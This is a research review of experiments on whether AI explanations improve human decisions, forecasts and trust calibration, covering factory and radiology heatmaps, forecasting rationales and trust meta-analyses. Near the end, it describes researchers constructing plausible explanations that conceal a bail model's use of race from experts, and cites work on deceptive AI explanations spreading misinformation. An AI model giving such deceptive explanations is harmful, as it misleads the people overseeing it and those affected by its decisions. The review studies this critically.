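In most experiments, people never find out whether the AI's advice was right, so they have little chance to learn when to follow it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that this makes explanations look less useful than they could be. They re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed and found only ten in which participants were told the correct answers as they worked.

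They then compared the combinations with the better of the person and the AI alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combinations did worse (*g* = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, the estimate favored the combinations, but the interval included zero (*g* = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference when people saw no explanations. Berger and colleagues think that feedback lets people learn to use an explanation to tell when the AI is reliable.

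For example, a radiologist might see the AI highlight the edge of the lung in several X-rays and learn each time that its diagnosis was wrong. She could then be more careful when it highlights the edge again. Without feedback, she would see the same highlights but have no way to connect them with the mistakes.

The idea is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the comparison is between different experiments with different tasks, people and AI systems. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes from only four papers, and its interval includes zero. When Berger and colleagues added other features of the studies to the analysis one at a time, the direction of the effect stayed the same, but four papers are too few to rule out other causes. Berger and colleagues also count 172 effect sizes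 with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues counted 142 in the same collection, so the two teams seem to have classified some of the experiments differently.

In one of the four papers, by Bansal and colleagues, every combination of people and AI did better than either alone. They had matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which leaves more room for such a gain. People who saw only the AI's confidence gained about as much as those who saw explanations. These results can therefore raise the average for explanations with feedback even though the explanations added little or nothing. The people who saw explanations also got feedback, so adding feedback doesn't reliably make explanations useful.

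The three other papers may have been more favourable. People may also need more than 50 reviews to learn what an explanation reveals about the AI's mistakes. Most papers report only average accuracy over a whole session, which would hide improvement towards the end. A much better test would randomly vary both explanations and feedback, and measure accuracy as people gained practice.

### Heatmaps in a factory and a radiology test

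In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found much larger benefits. They argued that earlier experiments often used simplified tasks and participants without relevant expertise, so they tested workers on the kind of work done in their own jobs.

In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of 200 circuit boards, of which 28 had defects such as a missing component. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had lesions. They saw a similar score, again with or without a heatmap.

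Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of defective boards and the percentage of faultless boards that a worker identified correctly. A worker who approved every board would be right on 86% of them but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
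| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory and 4.7 points in the radiology test, and people took no longer to decide. The factory workers followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones.

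However, the AI made few mistakes in either experiment. Judging by its published scores, it was wrong about five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Heatmaps helped factory workers mostly because they overruled the AI less often when it was right. The average worker judged about ten more of those boards correctly, but only about half a board more among those the AI got wrong.

The radiologists' results look more like those of Bansal and colleagues. Radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. This improved their accuracy because 45 of the AI's 50 predictions were correct, and they had been rejecting more than a quarter of those. They found no more lesions than before, but raised fewer false alarms about healthy patients. An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with a model can therefore be useful if they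 have been too sceptical of a good one.

Whether the radiologists did better than the AI depends on the measure. Radiologists with heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, slightly above the AI's 82.2%. But the AI classified 90% of the X-rays correctly, compared with roughly 79% for the radiologists. They missed fewer lesions than the AI but raised many more false alarms. A hospital would have to decide how many unnecessary follow-up scans it would accept to find one more lesion.

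In the factory, the AI's balanced accuracy was 95.6%, and 73.1% of the workers with heatmaps did better than that. Neither experiment included people working without the AI, so we can't tell whether people using the AI also did better than people alone. But both experiments compared the AI's advice with and without heatmaps, and people clearly did better with them.

### Can the person check the answer?

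*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them check the AI's answer. This would explain why some explanations help and most don't. The paper's main example is a maze in which a person has to decide whether there is a way through. If the AI says yes and highlights a path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching the maze herself.

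Suppose the AI answers yes for a set of mazes and is right on 70% of them, and the path it shows crosses a wall whenever it is wrong. A person gets 80% right on her own. She accepts the AI's answer when the path is valid and otherwise solves the maze herself. If the mazes the AI gets wrong are no harder for her than the others, she will be right 70% + (30% × 80%) = 94% of the time, better than either does alone. Without the path, she can't tell which answers to accept, and if she followed the AI on a random half of the mazes, she would be right only 75% of the time.

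Vasconcelos and co-authors tested people on a maze task, and according to Fok and Weld, highlighted paths made the AI's answers quicker to check on average. Highlighted paths work less well when the AI answers that there is no way through, because no single path can prove that. A person would have to search the whole maze to check.

On this account, faithfulness matters much less for judging a case than for predicting what a model will do. A valid path proves that the maze can be solved, even if the AI found its answer by some other method. A perfectly faithful feature attribution may show which words led the AI to call a hotel review fake without helping anyone find out whether the review is fake.

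Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier papers by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where they judged that it did, people using the AI's advice and explanation did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, two of which came from Bansal and colleagues, they did, but so did people shown only the AI's answer and confidence.

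The pattern is striking, but the results were already available when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, and they had no independent measure of how hard each answer was to check. Some of their classifications are also disputable. They count a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, but Bansal and colleagues, a team that included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed what appears to be the same experiment among those without complementary performance, because the AI was better than top trivia players.

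The account explains the results of Bansal and colleagues fairly well. A few highlighted words can't show whether a review is positive overall, so a person still has to read the rest of it, as she would without the AI. The arguments for the logic questions were even less useful for checking the AI's answers, because a researcher had written one for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone. Only 2% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed for that task mentioned using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

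It also fits the factory experiment. A worker who sees a heatmap over one corner of a circuit board can compare that corner with the picture of a faultless board and see whether a component is missing. This comparison takes little expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online, heatmaps improved the recruits' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as they had improved the factory workers'.

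The radiology results fit less well. A heatmap can direct a radiologist to a suspicious spot, but she may still be unsure whether the spot is a lesion, and the heatmap can't prove that the rest of the lung is clear. Yet accuracy improved only for healthy patients, and radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. The heatmaps may have reassured them without letting them check the AI's answers. Explanations can therefore improve accuracy without making advice easier to check, at least when the AI is usually right and people doubt it too much.

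A direct test would give people the same AI answers with explanations that took different amounts of effort to check, and measure how often they accepted right and wrong answers. If Fok and Weld are correct, easier checks should mainly help people catch mistakes. But for many of the decisions where people want explanations, they still couldn't check the answer itself. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will be arrested again can check whether the criminal record is accurate, but not whether the prediction is right, because it is about the future.

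## Do explanations help people forecast future events?

An explanation can help a forecaster by telling her something relevant to the event, but it can also mislead her by making one outcome easier to imagine. Very little direct evidence shows what happens when people see an AI's forecast with its reasons. Most of the relevant research is about people explaining events to themselves, using older forecasting software, or competing in forecasting tournaments.

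### Explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely

People who explain why something might happen, such as a government falling next year, usually become more confident that it will. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments that found this effect when people had to explain or imagine a possibility. He argues that people do these tasks by temporarily assuming that the possibility is true and asking how well it fits the evidence. He thinks this changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what information they look for, and leads them to neglect the alternatives. If he is right, an explanation can raise confidence even if it contains no good argument or new fact.

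Psychologists have found that the effect shrinks when people also explain the opposite outcome. This fits Koehler's account, since a forecaster who explains why the government might survive has to treat that outcome as true for a while too.

In these experiments, people came up with the explanations themselves. Explanations from someone else probably have a similar effect. Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently found that providing an explanation for an event increases confidence in it. An AI that explains only its most likely outcome could therefore make people too sure of that outcome.

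### When extra confidence makes a forecast worse

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event's true chance is *q* and a forecaster gives it a probability of *p*, her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

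The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the scores are:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, an explanation that moves a forecaster from 70% to 90% makes her expected Brier score as bad as if she had said 50%. The same explanation would help someone who started at 50% and moved only to 70%. Extra confidence therefore helps people who are too cautious, but more people seem to be overconfident. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite experiments in which answers that people called absolutely certain were wrong about 20% of the time. Those questions already had answers,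 but researchers who study geopolitical forecasts also report that overconfidence is more common than underconfidence.

The forecaster may not notice her mistake, because the event happens seven times out of ten, and each time it does, 0.9 scores better than 0.7. She would need results from many forecasts to see that the larger penalties when it doesn't happen outweigh these gains.

### Forecasts that come with explanations

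Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, gave 116 business students 30 graphs of what they said were stock prices. (A DSS, or decision support system, is software that advises people.) Each graph came with a forecast of the next price, a range meant to contain that price 95% of the time, and an explanation. The students could accept or change the forecast and the range. The researchers varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded, expecting long and confident ones to be more persuasive.

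The students changed between 41% and 45% of the price forecasts, whichever kind of explanation they saw. They changed the ranges least when explanations were both long and confident, but the effects were small. The researchers concluded that the results supported neither of their hypotheses.

The explanations could not have told the students anything about the next price. One attributed a rise to a new government subsidy, but a computer had generated the prices from a trend and random noise, and the forecasts came from a formula that used only past prices. Even so, many students found the explanations helpful. One class of 47 rated each explanation, and their final forecasts differed considerably by rating:

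| Student's rating of the explanation | Price forecasts changed | Average error of final forecast | Final ranges that contained the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 54.8% | 26.6% | 71.8% |
| No real value | 41.3% | 19.8% | 80.4% |
| Helpful | 26.9% | 16.0% | 84.8% |

This doesn't show that helpful explanations improved the forecasts. Students may have called an explanation helpful because they already agreed with the forecast. Half the graphs were also much noisier than the others, and a forecast for a noisy graph is likely to look less convincing and miss by more.

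Every student saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations were better than none. Gönül and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lawrence and co-authors in which explanations made people more confident and more likely to accept a program's forecasts. In other studies they cite, students kept overriding good advice from software even when they were paid for accuracy and could see that the software was outperforming them. An explanation might therefore help just by persuading people to leave the forecast unchanged, much as heatmaps helped radiologists who had been too sceptical of a good model.

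Two recent experiments used modern AI systems, but neither asked about future events. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people judged past hiring decisions, then saw an AI's recommendation with differing amounts of reasoning and judged again. In one phase, they also had a piece of information and were told that the AI lacked it. Seeing the reasoning made people trust the AI more and use their own information less. The same effect could make forecasts worse, since a person may have read news that the AI hasn't seen. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared AI answers with and without explanations, using logic questions with known answers.

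Researchers could test this directly by showing people an AI's forecasts of future events, including the reasons for a random half of them, and scoring everyone's final forecasts once the outcomes are known.

### Written reasons in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments come closer to this test, although their explanations come from people rather than models. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of people gave probabilities for political and economic events. Many also wrote short rationales for their forecasts.

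Rationales can be of very different kinds. Forecasters in a later tournament predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium- or longer-range missile that summer. One wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been two years earlier. The second rationale used a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often such events happen.

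*What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used software to look for such features in rationales. In the 2011–2015 tournament, forecasters who used more comparison classes over a season were more accurate (*r* = 0.32), as were those who weighed opposing views (*r* = 0.28). (The correlation *r* is 0 if two measures are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly.) The correlations were weaker, at 0.18 and 0.20, in a second tournament with 485 paid online workers. Forecasters' own reports of whether they had used a comparison class correlated less strongly with accuracy (*r* = 0.15) than the software's reading of their rationales did.

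In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model score 55,463 rationales from the same tournament for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as overconfidence or attention to timing, and combined the scores into one measure of quality. This measure correlated at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season but at only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, accounting for less than 4% of the variation in the latter. Some of the remaining variation is luck, because an event correctly given a 10% chance still happens one time in ten, and the forecast then scores badly.

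The measure was mainly useful for spotting bad forecasts. Forecasts whose rationales scored in the lowest ninth had Brier scores 0.13 worse than the median of other recent forecasts on the same question. In the third-lowest ninth, the difference was only 0.04, and it changed little after that. A forecaster's record predicted her accuracy over a season better than her rationales did (*r* = 0.70 against 0.55), which supports London's argument for trusting medical models based on their results.

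Human readers were worse than the language model at predicting forecast accuracy from rationales. In the final season, forecasters rated other people's rationales without seeing the accompanying probabilities. Across 5,190 rationales, the average rating had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with 0.23 for the automated measure. Readers preferred long rationales (*r* = 0.62 with a measure of length), but length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts. Readers may not always do worse, because in a separate forecasting study readers' ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the automated measure did.

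These correlations don't show that writing a better rationale makes a forecast better, since good forecasters may simply write better ones. An experiment in the tournament's fourth season is more informative. Some forecasters were randomly assigned to a condition that judged them on how well their rationales followed guidelines for good reasoning, and others to one that judged them on both rationales and accuracy. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues give these averages for people who had received training (higher accuracy is better, and zero is about average):

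| Group | Words per rationale | Standardised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 45.9 | 0.01 |
| Individuals judged on rationales | 61.9 | 0.00 |
| Individuals judged on both | 57.5 | 0.09 |
| Teams | 53.6 | 0.21 |
| Teams judged on rationales | 73.2 | 0.18 |
| Teams judged on both | 68.4 | 0.22 |

People whose rationales were judged wrote more, but those judged on rationales alone did not forecast more accurately. The averages include only people who wrote rationales for at least ten questions, so the groups may no longer be perfectly comparable.

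Teams did better than individuals, and team members had to justify their forecasts to one another. Reading each other's reasons may have helped, but so may sharing news and correcting each other's mistakes. The ratings experiment could have separated some of these effects, because readers had already made their forecasts and could revise them after rating a rationale. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues analysed only the ratings, so their results don't show whether reading a good rationale improved the reader's forecast.

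### Understanding lives without predicting them

An explanation can't help much if nobody has the information needed to make a good forecast. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes from rich data. Their Fragile Families Challenge used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

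160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest. The organisers already had the remaining outcomes and kept them hidden, so this wasn't strictly forecasting. A real forecast would have been harder, because the teams would have had no outcomes from age 15 to learn from.

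The organisers scored each set of predictions by

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *y* is the true outcome, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average in the training data. Out of a possible 1, the best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would have been with the average. For yes-or-no outcomes such as eviction, the score measures the improvement in the Brier score, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that such scores are hard to compare when some events are much rarer than others.

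The best models, many of them complex, were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The regression beat many of the teams' models. Rudin and Shmueli would expect a simple model to do well on a noisy problem like this.

Researchers had published more than 750 articles using data from the same study, so Salganik and colleagues ask how they could understand these lives and still predict them so badly. Perhaps researchers understand less than they think. Or perhaps understanding doesn't require predicting individuals, since a researcher can describe a gap in wealth between two groups, or find one of its causes, without predicting one person's wealth. Current theories may also be right but incomplete, because they don't explain why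 life outcomes are so hard to predict. Garip (2020) recommends testing models on new data even when the goal isn't prediction.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended school online that term from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then made him work upstairs, and his grades recovered. Another child struggled after her father died and her mother became depressed.

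These explanations are plausible, but they depend on events that happened after the data ended at age nine. The interviews also turned up causes that the survey could have recorded but didn't, such as an elderly neighbour who got one girl ready for school each morning. But the interviews did not yield a short list of extra questions that would have much improved the predictions.

Other kinds of data may improve predictions more. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models using essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted cognitive and educational outcomes about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. The researchers add that prediction alone doesn't show why the essays were informative.

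A faithful explanation of the Challenge's best model could have shown Charles's teacher which facts about his childhood led to the prediction of 3.15, but she could not have learned about the basement from it. It might have been more useful to tell her how far the model's predictions usually were from children's actual grades, so that she didn't trust the number too much.

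## Do explanations raise trust, and does that trust follow accuracy?

On average, people trust AI systems slightly more when the systems are more explainable, but results vary widely between studies, and some explanations have lowered trust. Higher trust does not reliably mean that people are making better judgements. Explanations can lead people to follow a model more often without making them more accurate, and in one experiment doctors became less accurate with no clear change in their trust.

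### The average correlation

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218) between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Squaring the correlation gives 0.038, so explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Much of the rest may have little to do with how a system works. In one project they describe, people in Vienna used a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation hardly affected their trust, which came mainly from knowing that researchers had made the tool rather than a for-profit company.

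The narrow interval applies only to the average correlation. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance (*I*² = 78.3). They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. Explainability could therefore be almost unrelated to trust in one setting and moderately correlated with it in another.

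Results from individual experiments vary in the same way. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that rules, pictures and written explanations all raised scores on a trust questionnaire in an optimisation task. But in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations of a software agent's behaviour lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. People trusted the agent more when the explanation covered only why it had done one thing instead of another.

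Elsewhere in the meta-analysis, Atf and Lewis give the correlation as 0.194, with a different interval, and they call it weak in some places and moderate in others. These discrepancies are too small to change the conclusion, but the choice of studies is a bigger concern. They say they excluded studies that didn't report the main statistics, such as a correlation coefficient, and that this ruled out many qualitative studies. Yet they describe 30 of the 90 studies they kept as measuring trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Those studies may also have reported numbers, but Atf and Lewis don't explain how they obtained correlations from them.

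The other 60 studies used surveys and questionnaires, so the result is mostly about reported trust. Atf and Lewis don't report how many studies randomly assigned people to see explanations. If the same people rate both a system's explanations and their trust in it, those who like the system may rate both highly. The correlation is weak evidence that adding an explanation would raise trust, and no evidence about whether the systems deserved that trust.

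### More reliance with the same accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. People see its answers with or without explanations, and when they reject an answer, they give the opposite one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers followed | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Reliance | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
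| People's own accuracy | 70 + 10 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The explanations raise reliance from 80% to 92%, but accuracy stays at 80%. People follow six more right answers and six more wrong ones, so the six-point gain and six-point loss in accuracy cancel out. In general, if explanations lead people to follow *r* more right answers and *w* more wrong ones, reliance rises by *r* + *w* and accuracy changes by *r* − *w*.

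Explanations also make reliance less calibrated in this example. Without explanations, people follow 87.5% of the model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, a difference of 37.5 points. With explanations, they follow 95% and 80%, a difference of 15 points. Because the model is right four times as often as it is wrong, accuracy doesn't fall.

The example resembles a finding by Bansal and colleagues. In tasks with beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

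### Feedback and explanations compared

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) measured reliance and accuracy in the same people, first in an experiment with 800 participants and then in a repeat with 711 others. Participants saw the ages, interests and mutual ratings of couples who had met through speed dating, and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI's prediction for each couple and could revise their own.

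Some people also saw a bar chart of the features that mattered most to the model overall, some saw a chart for that couple, and some saw no chart. After each final answer, some people in each group learned what the couple had actually decided. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, or how far people moved towards the AI's prediction, and accuracy by the error in their final estimates. The table gives 95% intervals for each effect, in standard deviations, and a negative effect on error is an improvement.

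| What people received | Reliance, first experiment | Reliance, second experiment | Error, first experiment | Error, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 | −0.27 to −0.06 | −0.17 to 0.06 |
| Chart for the whole model | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.04 | −0.11 to 0.12 |
| Chart for the couple | −0.004 to 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.30 | −0.15 to 0.06 | −0.11 to 0.12 |

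Feedback clearly increased reliance in both experiments and accuracy in one. The charts had no clear effect on accuracy in either. They probably increased reliance a little, since the middle of every interval is above zero. But these estimates are about half as large as those for feedback, and they depended on how the researchers treated cases where a person and the AI already nearly agreed.

The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so relying on it more should have improved their accuracy. The charts may not have increased reliance enough to make that improvement measurable. Even with feedback, accuracy rose less than reliance did.

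Feedback also led people to adjust their reliance on the AI based on results. In an exploratory analysis, people who had followed the AI and done worse than they would have alone followed it less when judging the next couple. People without feedback showed no such change, as they couldn't know that following the AI had made them do worse. But after a bad experience, people's errors on the next couple tended to increase, probably because the AI was still usually more accurate than they were.

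Explanations have one practical advantage over feedback because people can see them before anyone knows the outcome. A doctor who predicts whether a patient will develop a disease in twenty years can't wait for feedback before deciding how much to trust the model.

### Clinicians reading breast images

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked alone at first, then with four versions of an AI that was 81% accurate, with ten images for each version. They rated their trust in each suggestion on a five-point scale. These are the averages that the researchers' statistical model implies:

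| What the AI showed | Trust | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer | 3.03 | 73.6% |
| Answer and probabilities | 2.98 | 74.1% |
| Answer, probabilities and suspected location of the tumour | 3.09 | 66.3% |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence | 2.89 | 66.8% |

Both drops in accuracy of about seven points were statistically significant, but none of the changes in trust was. The clinicians also took longer with the most detailed version and found it harder to understand than the answer alone.

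This is good evidence that more explanation doesn't always raise trust, but weaker evidence that locating the tumour made the clinicians less accurate. Everyone used the four versions in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images could also have lowered their accuracy. The clinicians were more accurate with the AI than without it, and they reported more trust in its suggestions than they'd had in medical AI beforehand. So using the system may have mattered more to them than how much it explained.

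*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) examines the effect of the AI's stated confidence in what appears to be the same experiment. Clinicians trusted the AI less (by 0.16 points), agreed with it less and took longer to decide when it gave its answer a probability below 90% than when it gave no probability. This is how calibrated trust should work if the AI was wrong more often when it stated a lower probability.

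The researchers' own figures also don't support their claim that high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance. Trust rose by 0.10 points, and neither that increase nor the increase in agreement was statistically significant. They report a 1.5-point fall in accuracy with high confidence as significant but an 8.7-point fall with low confidence as not significant, which is odd enough to suggest an error in the table.

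### Explanations with no information

If people trust a system more because an explanation tells them something about it, an empty explanation shouldn't have the same effect. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her co-authors tested a similar idea in 1978 and found that people were more likely to agree to a request if it came with a reason, and that a meaningless reason worked almost as well as a real one. They thought people complied out of habit whenever someone gave a reason. When the request was more demanding, people paid attention and a real reason worked better.

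Malin Eiband and co-authors used this idea of "placebic" explanations in 2019 to study trust in intelligent systems. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) warns that users can trust meaningless explanations. It therefore calls it a dark pattern, or manipulative design, to present a language model's account of itself as a real explanation.

Empty explanations don't always persuade people, though. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) had people label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then label them again with a model's help. The analysis covered 286 people, who each saw one of three models that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The model highlighted about four words that had determined its answer, about four random words, or none.

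The researchers checked the highlights by giving each model only the highlighted words. With the real highlights, the models nearly always gave the same answer as they had for the whole tweet. With random words they did so about three times in four. The table shows the average scores on a 19-item trust questionnaire:

| Model's accuracy | Real highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
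| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The model's accuracy affected trust most, and highlights never raised trust. Random highlights lowered trust in the model that was 76% accurate, perhaps because people who saw it make several mistakes looked to the highlights for an explanation and found nonsense. With the most accurate model, real highlights lowered trust as much as random ones did.

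People could easily judge whether a tweet was offensive, so they could see how accurate the model was. That probably helped their trust follow its accuracy, and trust might follow accuracy less closely with medical images. People also confused accuracy with predictability. They rated the model with 3% accuracy as much less predictable than the one with 97% accuracy, even though the first always gave the opposite answer to the second.

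Participants' behaviour didn't match the trust they reported. Papenmeier and her co-authors counted how often people who had labelled a tweet correctly switched to the model's wrong label. With the 97% model, they did so in 36% of the possible cases with real highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. The group without highlights reported the most trust but was the least likely to adopt the model's mistakes. The researchers warn that this measure varies a lot, and a model that is right 97% of the time makes few mistakes to adopt. But if the pattern is real, the main danger of the explanations is that they lead people to accept wrong labels, which a questionnaire alone would not have revealed.

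### Explanations that mislead

A misleading explanation can do more harm than an empty one, because its reasons sound plausible. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model from rules that used race and gender to decide which defendants were too risky to release on bail. They then generated an explanation that left out both and cited features experts would want to see, such as prior jail time and missed court dates. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation as when they saw its actual rules. That ratio implies that at most about one in ten experts trusted the model after seeing the rules.

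The explanation could imitate the model without mentioning race because other features carry some of the same information. Suppose a model denies bail to everyone in one ethnic group and grants it to everyone else, and the members of that group all live in one district where nobody else lives. An explanation that cites only the district will match every output. Researchers often judge this kind of explanation by how often it matches the model, so this one would get a perfect score.

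Lakkaraju and Bastani also work out when such explanations exist if the match is less than perfect. They measure the error between any two models, for instance by how often their outputs differ. Their argument uses three quantities:

- *L* is the error of the best readable explanation of the model, with no features ruled out.
- *ε<sub>R</sub>* is the error of the best substitute for the model that avoids the forbidden features.
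- *ε<sub>A</sub>* is the extra error from explaining that substitute in a way that experts would accept.

The acceptable explanation then differs from the original model in at most *L* + 2*ε<sub>R</sub>* + *ε<sub>A</sub>* of cases. *ε<sub>R</sub>* counts twice because the argument goes from the model to its substitute and back. If *L* is 4%, *ε<sub>R</sub>* is 2% and *ε<sub>A</sub>* is 1%, the explanation matches at least 91% of the model's outputs. Experts satisfied with a 90% match would accept it and never learn that the model uses race.

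The researchers in this experiment set out to deceive people, so their results don't show how often ordinary explanations mislead. But a company that wanted approval for its model could do the same, and software that chooses among equally good explanations could produce a misleading one by accident. Explanations can also mislead people outside bail decisions. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that explanations from deceptive systems can strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

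The experiment also supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models, because when the experts saw the model's actual rules, they correctly trusted it less.

### Was calibrated trust always the aim?

People who favour explanations can reply that nobody should want trust for its own sake. DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced a large explainable AI programme in 2016, partly to help users "appropriately trust" AI systems. Rudin and co-authors likewise write that interpretable models can create distrust as well as trust.

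Calibrated trust is a sensible aim, but it hasn't always been the main one. In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Glenski and colleagues trace the link between explanations and trust to developers who wanted people to accept their systems. In 2000, for example, researchers tested which explanations made customers accept more of a program's recommendations, and in 2006 others wrote about designing "trust-inducing interfaces". The phrase "appropriate trust" became common only after the DARPA announcement. Davis and colleagues think most researchers should measure whether explanations help people do a task instead of measuring trust. They expect trust to grow as people use a system that is useful and reliable.

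Only some studies have measured whether explanations make trust or reliance better calibrated, and their results are mixed. According to Ahn and colleagues, Wang and Yin compared four kinds of explanation in 2021 by counting how often people followed a model when it was right and when it was wrong. None improved calibration on a task that participants knew little about. On a more familiar task, two kinds of feature attribution helped slightly, but counterfactual explanations and similar examples did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people the model's formula made them worse at correcting one of its large errors. In Hong and Roth's study, students became much more confident in their predictions of a language model, but their predictions hardly improved.

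Other results are more encouraging. The factory workers studied by Senoner and colleagues followed more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones when they saw heatmaps. Davis and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and co-authors in which people identified trees from pictures of leaves. People did about as well as the model when they saw only its answers, which suggests that they mostly copied it, but they did better than the model when they also saw explanations.

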